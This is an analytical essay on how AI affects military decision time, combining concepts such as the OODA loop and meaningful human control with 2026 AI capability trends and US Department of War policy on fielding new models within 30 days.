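# AI, the Speed of Change and Military Decision Time

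## What is military decision time, and what would it mean for humans to fall behind?

Military decision time is the time a person has to think between realizing that a choice is necessary and the last moment the choice can still take effect. A staff planning a campaign may have weeks, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to find possible targets, sort intelligence and recommend what to strike, in large part because they want to make and carry out decisions at a higher rate, or tempo, than their opponents can.

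People can fall behind in two ways. They may not have time to judge a machine's output before someone has to act on it, or the technology may change faster than they can learn it. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, are replaced within months, and the people who use, test and regulate them have to learn each new one in that time. A force can keep up in one way and fall behind in the other. An air-defence gun that has been in service for decades may be thoroughly familiar to its crew and still fire faster than they can think. Users of a planning tool may have a whole afternoon to consider its advice and still misjudge it because the tool replaced a familiar version last week.

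### Basic terms

Suppose a drone films a truck under trees at the edge of a village. The truck may be a rocket launcher that has just fired, or it may belong to a farmer. A launcher would drive off about twenty minutes after stopping. An officer at brigade headquarters has to decide whether to shell the truck.

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described this kind of work as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop. The drone's video is the observation, and working out what the truck is and who lives nearby is orientation. The officer then decides, and a gun battery acts. Officers often read the loop as a race to finish first, but constant observation also lets a commander wait to commit until the situation is clearer. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, found that militaries hope to speed up the cycle with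 AI, which in theory they could use in every phase.

The kill chain is narrower than the OODA loop and consists of the steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. Someone spots the truck, fixes its position, tracks it, picks a weapon, fires, and studies new video to see what the shells hit. A completed kill chain includes a strike, whereas an OODA loop can end in a decision to leave the truck alone.

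A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions but leaves the formal decision to a person. In the example, a program labels the truck a launcher, attaches a score of 92 percent and proposes a battery to fire at it. The officer can accept, change or reject the proposal. Such tools long predate AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a simple formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same figures. Systems that learn from large amounts of data are harder to follow because users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

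An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Here the brigade would send a small drone with a warhead to circle over the district and attack whatever its sensors match to a launcher. Nobody would look at this truck before the drone attacked it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2015) explained that a homing missile is different because, although it steers itself, a person launches it at a specific target.

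A person in the loop must approve each action, so a battery doesn't fire until an officer approves. A person on the loop supervises and can intervene. For example, a circling drone shows its chosen target on a screen and attacks unless an officer stops it. The same weapon can allow both kinds of control. *In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) described the US Navy's Aegis air-defence system, which has four modes. In the most restrictive mode, people work with the computer to judge what to shoot at and when. In another, the operators receive the data, but the system works without their input. The operators can override the system in any mode.

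That power may mean little when time is short. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misclassified two allied aircraft as Iraqi rockets and shot both down. The crews had only a few seconds to intervene. Singer concluded that the human role had shrunk to a veto that the crews were unwilling to use. For this reason, lawyers and diplomats speak of meaningful human control, in which a person has the information, time and authority to change the outcome. An officer who sees the 92 percent score but not the video lacks the information. Whether the officer has enough time can be calculated.

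### A time budget

The time left for thought is what remains of the available window after every other step has taken its share:

H = W − D − P − V − X

H is human thinking time. W is the window, which here runs from the launcher's arrival under the trees until a strike would be too late. The other letters stand for the steps that use up that time. The minutes in the table are invented.

| Term | Without AI | With AI |
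|---|---|---|
| W: window before action is useless | 20 | 20 |
| D: detecting the truck | 5 | 2 |
| P: processing the data into an identification | 8 | 1 |
| V: checking the machine's output | 0 | 6 |
| X: transmitting the order and carrying it out | 4 | 4 |
| **H: human thinking time** | **3** | **7** |

The software saves ten minutes on detection and processing, and checking its answer takes six, so the officer gains four minutes. If the check took twelve minutes, the officer would have one minute left, less than without the software. AI adds thinking time only when checking its output takes less time than the AI saves elsewhere.

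The middle column contains a zero because analysts who spend eight minutes on the video learn why they think the truck is a launcher, while the software delivers a label in one minute without that understanding. The analysts have built situational awareness, which means they have perceived what is present, understood what it means and formed a view of what will happen next. When the label comes from the software, somebody still has to rebuild enough of that awareness to trust or reject it.

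Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argued that checking an AI system's answer may cancel the time the system saves. They had no measurements, but gave three reasons why checking takes long. Tests of an AI system measure its average accuracy, which does not establish whether a particular answer is right. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that a human observer would easily avoid, as researchers have found by designing inputs to fool them. And because the processing is opaque, finding out why a system gave its answer takes even more time. They were writing about warnings of nuclear attack, where a single false alarm could be catastrophic. When the stakes are lower, as in choosing a road for a supply convoy, a quick check may be enough, which would preserve most of the time saved.

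The subtraction is crude because in practice the steps overlap, and an officer starts to weigh the options while the checks are still running. But it does show what happens when the window closes early. If launcher crews learn to leave after twelve minutes, the right-hand column comes to minus one. The officer must then let the truck go, skip the check, or have decided beforehand what the guns may fire at. Armed forces already decide beforehand in some kinds of defence. The C-RAM system that Singer described in Iraq and Afghanistan, for example, shot down rockets and mortar rounds without a human command.

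### Inherent and induced time scarcity

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time scarcity. Inherent time scarcity comes from physics or an enemy's action. Their example is a nuclear missile, which typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. A launcher that drives away before it can be hit is a smaller example.

Induced time scarcity comes from one's own organisation, when superiors expect people to decide as fast as a machine produces results. The example given is Israel's use of AI to list bombing targets in Gaza, as reported by +972 Magazine and Local Call in investigations that drew on anonymous sources. One source complained that superiors judged the targeting staff by how many targets they produced. In the village example, an order to clear sixty trucks an hour would create this kind of scarcity. Each truck would get one minute, even if it had a flat tyre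 and could not move until evening.

A commander can end an induced shortage of time by withdrawing the order that caused it. An inherent shortage can be eased only by earlier detection, faster weapons, or forces that can survive a delay. The two are hard to tell apart from inside a headquarters, because commanders who hurry their reviewers can usually say that the enemy leaves them no choice. People who argue that a force with human review will lose to one without it are also claiming that the shortage is inherent. Testing that claim means asking what would have happened to the target, or to one's own troops, if the reviewer had taken another ten minutes.

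### Early predictions

The prediction that combat will become too fast for human decisions predates today's AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, the retired army colonel Thomas Adams expected weapons that would be "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. He thought human operators would become supervisors who stand by in case of a malfunction, and that this was probably unavoidable even if nobody wanted it. The evidence at the time was cruise missiles, automatic ship-defence guns and official plans. A US Senate committee had just set goals for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be uncrewed within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The armed forces missed both deadlines. That is a reason to distrust the dates in such forecasts, but it is weaker evidence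 against the overall trend.

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, gave the idea a lasting name, "hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine waged future of conflict* (2017) introduced their article "On Hyperwar" as a series of vivid vignettes. The American Security Project's *Hyperwar* reproduces their definition: a conflict in which human decision making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that a cycle takes almost no time. Husain and Allen wrote elsewhere that humans would still give broad instructions, while machines planned, executed and made thousands of individual decisions. In terms of the time budget, people would do their thinking before the window opened.

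Later that year, *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) described a similar discussion in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some Chinese military thinkers anticipated a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which the human mind could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. Commanders would then move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping ultimate authority without taking part in each decision. Elsa Kania was careful not to present this as doctrine. The PLA had no agreed theory of AI in war, and its tendency to centralize authority could make its leaders reluctant to delegate to machines. Much of the excitement dated from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol.

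Kania also found that the PLA had studied American military plans closely and borrowed several of its concepts from American writings, so the agreement between American and Chinese writers is not independent confirmation. Both sides were also extrapolating from faster weapons and better software. The mechanism they described may be right about the pressure on people, but it doesn't show that people have already given way.

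### From better AI to shorter decision time

Progress in AI can cut decision time in two ways. The more obvious is that machines take over more of the steps. If everything else stays the same, this lowers D and P and raises H. But an opponent with similar software will move the launcher sooner, which shrinks W. The brigade's own software may also flag forty trucks where analysts used to find four, so the minutes saved on each truck go into dealing with the others. And once every other step runs at machine speed, the officer's approval is the slowest part of the chain, which makes it the obvious place to look for further savings.

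Automation bias makes time saved this way hard to notice. It is the tendency to accept machine output without looking for, or acting on, contrary evidence. An officer who has stopped checking still approves each strike, so the log still records a human decision.

The other route works over months. People learn a tool's faults by using it. After a season, the officers in the example might know that their software mistakes log trailers for launch tubes and be able to rule that out in seconds. A new model may handle trailers perfectly but fail on something nobody has noticed yet, so the officers have to check everything again, or they will keep checking for the wrong thing. If a unit needs four months to learn a model's weak points and gets a new model every six months, it understands its tool for two months out of every six.

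American policy now favours replacing AI models quickly. The military AI strategy of January 2026 treats speed as decisive. It calls for arrangements with vendors that allow the latest models to enter service within 30 days of their public release, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) compared this with the 18 months that Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on the government's top-secret cloud. Testers may not have spent those 18 months studying GPT-4's faults, but users elsewhere had that time to find some of them. A 30-day schedule leaves users very little time to do so.

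Still, there is a good argument for replacing models quickly. New models are usually better, and keeping an old one because officers know its faults means keeping those faults. Suppose the new software mislabels two trucks in a hundred, while the old software mislabelled five. The new software is safer for the people in the trucks. But until the officers have worked with it for a while, they cannot tell which labels deserve a second look, so they have to check all hundred with the same care.

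## How fast are AI capabilities improving?

How often officers have to relearn a tool depends partly on how often a better one comes out. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen models took the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale of general AI ability, or about one every seven and a half weeks. If a unit needs four months to learn a model's weak points, as in the earlier example, an army that always switched to the top-scoring model would never have finished learning one.

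It is harder to say how much better each new leader was, because researchers measure ability in several ways and the results don't all rise at the same rate.

### Benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by combining scores from many benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. A single benchmark is no longer useful for comparing new models once they all solve nearly all of it, but a combined scale can compare models released years apart. GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 150 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scored 162. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record 174 for Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it a week later.

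The record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. These models write out long chains of working before they answer. Among models without that ability, the record rose by 6 points a year. One year of progress at the newer rate is about equal to the gap between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released 22 months later.

Epoch's trend line, extended to 12 November, gives 168, with a 90 percent interval from 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 is well above the line but just inside that interval. It would take several more models this far above the line to show that the trend has steepened.

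The index scale comes from a statistical model of test results, so a rise from 160 to 174 need not add as much ability as a rise from 126 to 140. The choice of tests also matters. Epoch AI's April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures and found a speed-up in three of them, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of programming problems that allows a model five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch says this may be because developers had not aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. Developers may not have aimed it at battlefield conditions either.

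### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve relating their success rate to task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent success.

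A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually works several times faster than a person. Its success rate also varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

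*Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated METR's figures with a larger set of tasks. It put GPT-4's time horizon at under four minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at more than five hours. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double.

| Models released | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
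| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

Growth looks faster when measured from a later starting date, which suggests acceleration. But it also looks faster when METR changes the tasks, which does not make the models any better. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. By May 2026 even this set was too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

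METR's next update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was fast and had become harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gave the doubling time in the original plot as four months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon would grow to forty hours, a full working week, within a year.

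In February, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that the growth was exponential. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR says it doesn't use such curves because their early part looks exponential, so small differences in the data can shift the predicted ceiling enormously. Evidence since February also supports METR's view. In its November update, METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities, and the record on the ECI rose by almost 18 points between February and November.

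### Paid projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measured the share in which the agent's result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at a high effort setting.

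About half of that rise came with one release. In Anthropic's table, its own earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21 percent. Anyone who judged AI agents by Opus 5.5 in September would have underestimated the best agent in November by half.

Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional standard on almost six in ten projects. Unlike a client, the officer who has to decide about the truck often cannot send poor work back.

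### What pretraining loss measures

The most dramatic figure of 2026 comes from a different kind of measure. A frontier model goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for results such as a solved problem or a working program. Pretraining loss measures only how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

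L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, the loss L would be ln 4, or about 1.39. Perplexity expresses the loss as e raised to the power L, which is 4 in this case, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

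Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that they are key to understanding progress in AI. He regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from training a better predictor.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses these figures for METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2 percent a year and now falls by about 14 percent. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing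 power and data used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

### Why sevenfold is misleading

The main problem is the comparison period. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models are almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher on the ECI. Most of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning and reasoning, which the loss figures leave out. Similarly, Lorica (2026) noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

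OpenAI's models provide a rough check. The company's best score on the ECI rose from 156 in February 2026 to about 174 in November, or about 23 points a year. That is about 1.6 times the longer-term trend of 14 points a year. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points in either direction, so even this rate may overstate the change.

Nobody knows how to convert loss into skills. A small drop in loss might bring an important new ability or nothing a user would notice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he stressed that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

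The measurement may exaggerate the bend. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI admits its test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, but was concerned that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress. The change came too early to cause a bend in 2026, but it could make the curve look too flat in the preceding years.

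The bend may also have a more mundane explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If the company then applied spare computing power to the improved method, loss would fall steeply for a while without AI systems doing any of the research. gw did not claim to be certain of this, only that any other explanation should have to explain the bend better.

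To explain why loss bends sharply while the ECI does not, METR has since suggested that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, but loss measures its predictions one token at a time. A model could therefore become much better at single predictions without improving as much on long problems.

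### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The dispute over acceleration is mostly about whether AI now does enough AI research to make the next models arrive sooner. If it does, and the effect compounds, armed forces will have less time than they do now with each model before the next one arrives.

The strongest evidence that AI progress is accelerating comes from one company, Anthropic, where METR's staff had access to internal data and interviewed employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the whole case. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that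 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which it defines as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal opinion.

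The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interpreted the same trend differently in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's made a similar jump in late 2025. If the second jump were a new acceleration on top of the first, the overall record should now be rising about four times as fast as it did originally, but it isn't. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI. In that case its progress should settle at the new rate, whereas a feedback loop should make it speed up again. Another year of scores would help decide between these explanations.

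Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

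Both accounts can be true. AI may do a large part of the work on each new model while models improve at the usual rate, if further improvements are also getting harder to find. The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving. METR (2026) also found other evidence hard to interpret. Many tests of AI research ability have no human results for comparison, or use problems simpler than those at the frontier. It is also very difficult to run an accurate experiment that compares researchers with and without AI.

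Forecasters draw very different dates from this uncertain evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. If that lab has only made a one-time jump, the case for such early dates is much weaker.

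The researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The 2027 and 2040 forecasts do not describe exactly the same event, so the gap between them is smaller than the dates suggest. Even 2040 is soon for a navy, because a warship ordered today could still be in service then.

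### Do the gains carry over to military work?

Most of the measured progress is on work that somebody can check. METR's main task set consists of self-contained, clearly specified problems that software can mark automatically. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's *Notes* also report that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass automated tests.

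Reinforcement learning helps to explain the pattern. Newsroom America reported that it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and organisations to adapt more slowly.

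The brigade may never learn what the truck under the trees was. If the guns fire, the shells may destroy the evidence, and if the truck drives off, the brigade may not see it again. A developer can generate millions of programming problems with known solutions, but can't generate millions of correctly labelled videos of the enemy's newest launcher, filmed in winter through that kind of forest.

The shortage of examples may matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of public model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs 3.7 times. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier training run and used text, so the ratio may not hold for drone video. If the ratio roughly holds, a newer general model will bring only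 part of the improvement an army needs, because the rest depends on data the army must collect itself.

Even a record score on a fixed benchmark doesn't show how well a model will perform against an enemy who adapts to it, because the questions stay the same when a model learns to answer them. A launcher crew who find out that the software identifies launchers by their tubes can cover the tubes with a farm tarpaulin or leave a dummy launcher in the next village. The software may then become less accurate from one month to the next even though nobody has changed it.

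Reliability is another obstacle. A model that succeeds half the time may be useful to a programmer, who can run the code and try again, but a commander planning a strike would want something much closer to certainty. METR publishes time horizons for 50 and 80 percent success but not for 99 percent, because measuring that would take many more tasks. It expects horizons at higher reliability to show a similar trend, but the tasks at any given date would be shorter.

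Other military work is much more like the benchmarks. Soldiers write software, search networks for weaknesses and plan fuel deliveries, and they can often test the results before relying on them. METR has found similar exponential trends in several domains, although the time horizons differ widely. A force may therefore get a model that improves rapidly at cyber operations and much more slowly at identifying trucks. Officers who have seen it write excellent code may trust its identifications of vehicles too much.

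### What the measures say about people

The scores are rising fast, whether or not the rise is accelerating. A military force that adopts the best model today should expect a clearly better one within months, at least for work that someone can check. But none of these scores come from tests in which a person had to use a model's answer before a deadline.

The ECI compares models on tests, and pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text. METR times people doing the tasks themselves, not checking an agent's work. The Remote Labor Index compares finished projects but does not measure how long a client would need to notice their flaws.

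Longer time horizons could leave people with less time to think. Suppose checking work takes a third as long as doing it by hand. An officer then needs twenty minutes to check an hour's work, but two hours and forty minutes to check eight hours' work. If the agent finishes the eight hours' work in one hour, checking it takes longer than producing it. Better models make fewer errors, but to justify lighter checks, the officer would have to know the error rate on the unit's own cases, which a general capability score does not provide.

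For a direct measure, researchers could give officers recommendations that contain planted errors, set a time limit and count how many errors the officers catch. They could repeat this with each new model and record how many weeks the officers take to learn its typical faults.

Specialists already struggle to test models as quickly as companies release them. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation and has the capacity to evaluate only some models. After its update of 8 May 2026, its list still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, all released in April.

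## Can armed forces and governments adapt as fast as the models change?

METR only has to measure new models, but an army has to buy them, install them on secure networks and train people to use them, while its government revises the rules on what the models may do. If all that takes longer than the interval between models, a newer model will always come out before the army is ready to use the previous one.

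### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued that human decision-making in general will struggle to keep up with technology. They argued that AI able to do the work of human researchers could bring a century of technical progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they compressed the history of 1925 to 2025 into one decade. In this version, physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the first atomic bomb explodes about 200 days later, and the Second World War lasts about seven months.

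The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted thirteen days. At ten times the speed it would last:

13 × 24 ÷ 10 ≈ 31 hours

President John F. Kennedy took just over six days from first seeing photographs of the Soviet missiles to announcing a naval blockade of Cuba. If decisions had to be made ten times faster, he would have had about fifteen hours. Many of his advisers wanted air strikes at first. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Nobody can test that claim, but he had watched the advisers change their minds.

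Faster invention alone would not have shortened the crisis, because Soviet ships would still have needed days to cross the Atlantic. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, including human thought, the same events would happen sooner. They worry about what they call asymmetric acceleration, in which research speeds up while people think, talk and learn at the old rate. They compare it to a century with the usual amount of invention in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

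For an army, faster change mostly means less time to learn. A staff that once had ten years to work out how to use and counter a new weapon would have one year. Decision time in a crisis shrinks only if the new weapons are also faster, or if leaders have to deal with several unfamiliar ones at once.

### What the argument assumes

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold and models do ten times as much work with the same computing power. If the two efforts were equal at one unit each, a year later AI would contribute 25 units and people 1.04, raising the total from 2 to about 26, or thirteenfold.

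For this to happen, the trends have to last until AI matches human researchers and for some time afterwards. AI also has to be able to do the open-ended parts of research, where its progress has been harder to show, and thirteen times the effort has to produce much faster progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that it would help least in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. Many weapons require such experiments, since engineers still have to build a missile and fly it. Armed forces would therefore notice the acceleration first in their software.

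The argument also rests on the assumption that people and institutions cannot speed up nearly as much as research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers might help significantly, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to remain a limit. The US government is now trying to speed up one very large institution.

### The 30-day rule

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued its AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He made delivery within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying models, so vendors that cannot update their products that quickly risk losing contracts.

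Hegseth also ordered officials to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, certification and security authorisation. Some of the changes deal with real causes of delay. For example, program managers must insist on modular systems, so that technicians can replace one model without rebuilding everything around it. But a new Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, including tests.

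Under the strategy, officials track how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. They base future funding mainly on use and mission effect. A project leader who delays a model for another month of testing will look worse on speed and may gain nothing on use or mission effect.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to revise their purchasing procedures within 120 days.

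The same 120-day deadline applied to standard methods for testing AI and to a training curriculum, so both were due around 3 October. That was almost nine months after Hegseth told the department to field new models within 30 days.

Trump also ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Otherwise a vendor could change a model while the officers using it still saw the same name. Agencies must review their AI guidance every year, but at the recent rate, about seven models would take the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index between reviews.

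Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but argue that the department has not built the capacity to judge what it now adopts so quickly. On 1 May it raised the number of vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding evaluators, test facilities or lawyers to match.

They also criticised Memorandum 11 for requiring new models within a month and for not naming an office responsible for assurance, the work of ensuring that AI systems are reliable and controllable. Both criticisms are overstated. The 30-day limit comes from Hegseth's strategy, and Trump gave the job of writing test methods to the director of national intelligence and to the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency. Kane and Chaudhry are right that the memorandum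 sets aside no money for assurance. Even its planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

### The July deadline

Hegseth's strategy named seven "pace-setting projects", including AI agents for battle management, faster combat simulations and GenAI.mil, a portal that gives personnel access to commercial models. Each project's intended users had to demonstrate it for the first time within six months, by 9 July. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status.

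The department may have held some demonstrations in private, since the strategy requires only internal progress reports. GenAI.mil was in wide use by July. The lack of public information about the other projects is only weak evidence that they failed, but it means outsiders cannot judge whether the faster approach works.

Two months after Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Finding enough people who understand the current models will probably take longer than setting those deadlines did.

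### Testing a model that keeps changing

Kane and Chaudhry describe the Pentagon's traditional approach as "test now, deploy forever". It suited older military AI, which did one task and stayed the same after testing. A test result applies only to the version tested, and a retrained model may have new faults.

Suppose testers want to show that the brigade's software mislabels fewer than 1 percent of trucks. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be:

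0.99ⁿ

If a model makes mistakes in 1 percent of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is 0.99^n, which falls below 5 percent when n reaches 299. Testers therefore need about 300 cases in a row without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the error rate is below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent. They have to start counting again with each new version.

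They could run the same 300 videos through the new version in an afternoon, and they should. But this finds only the kinds of faults that the videos cover. If the new model mistakes a launcher under a snow-covered net for a hay wagon, the test will miss the error until someone adds footage of such a launcher.

General reliability scores are no substitute. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave invented answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task. Those figures are already too old for an officer to use in judging how far to trust a current model.

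The table shows how testing and training would fit between releases if a full test took 12 weeks from a model's release and operators needed 16 weeks of use to learn the model's faults. The army in this example fields every model four weeks after release, roughly as the 30-day rule requires, and uses it until the next one arrives. The figures are invented, except the interval in the last row, which is the recent average time between new leaders on the Epoch index.

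| Weeks between models | Weeks in use before the test ends | Weeks in use with experienced operators |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 8 | 36 |
| 26 | 8 | 10 |
| 13 | 8 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the testers finish half a week after the army has stopped using the model.

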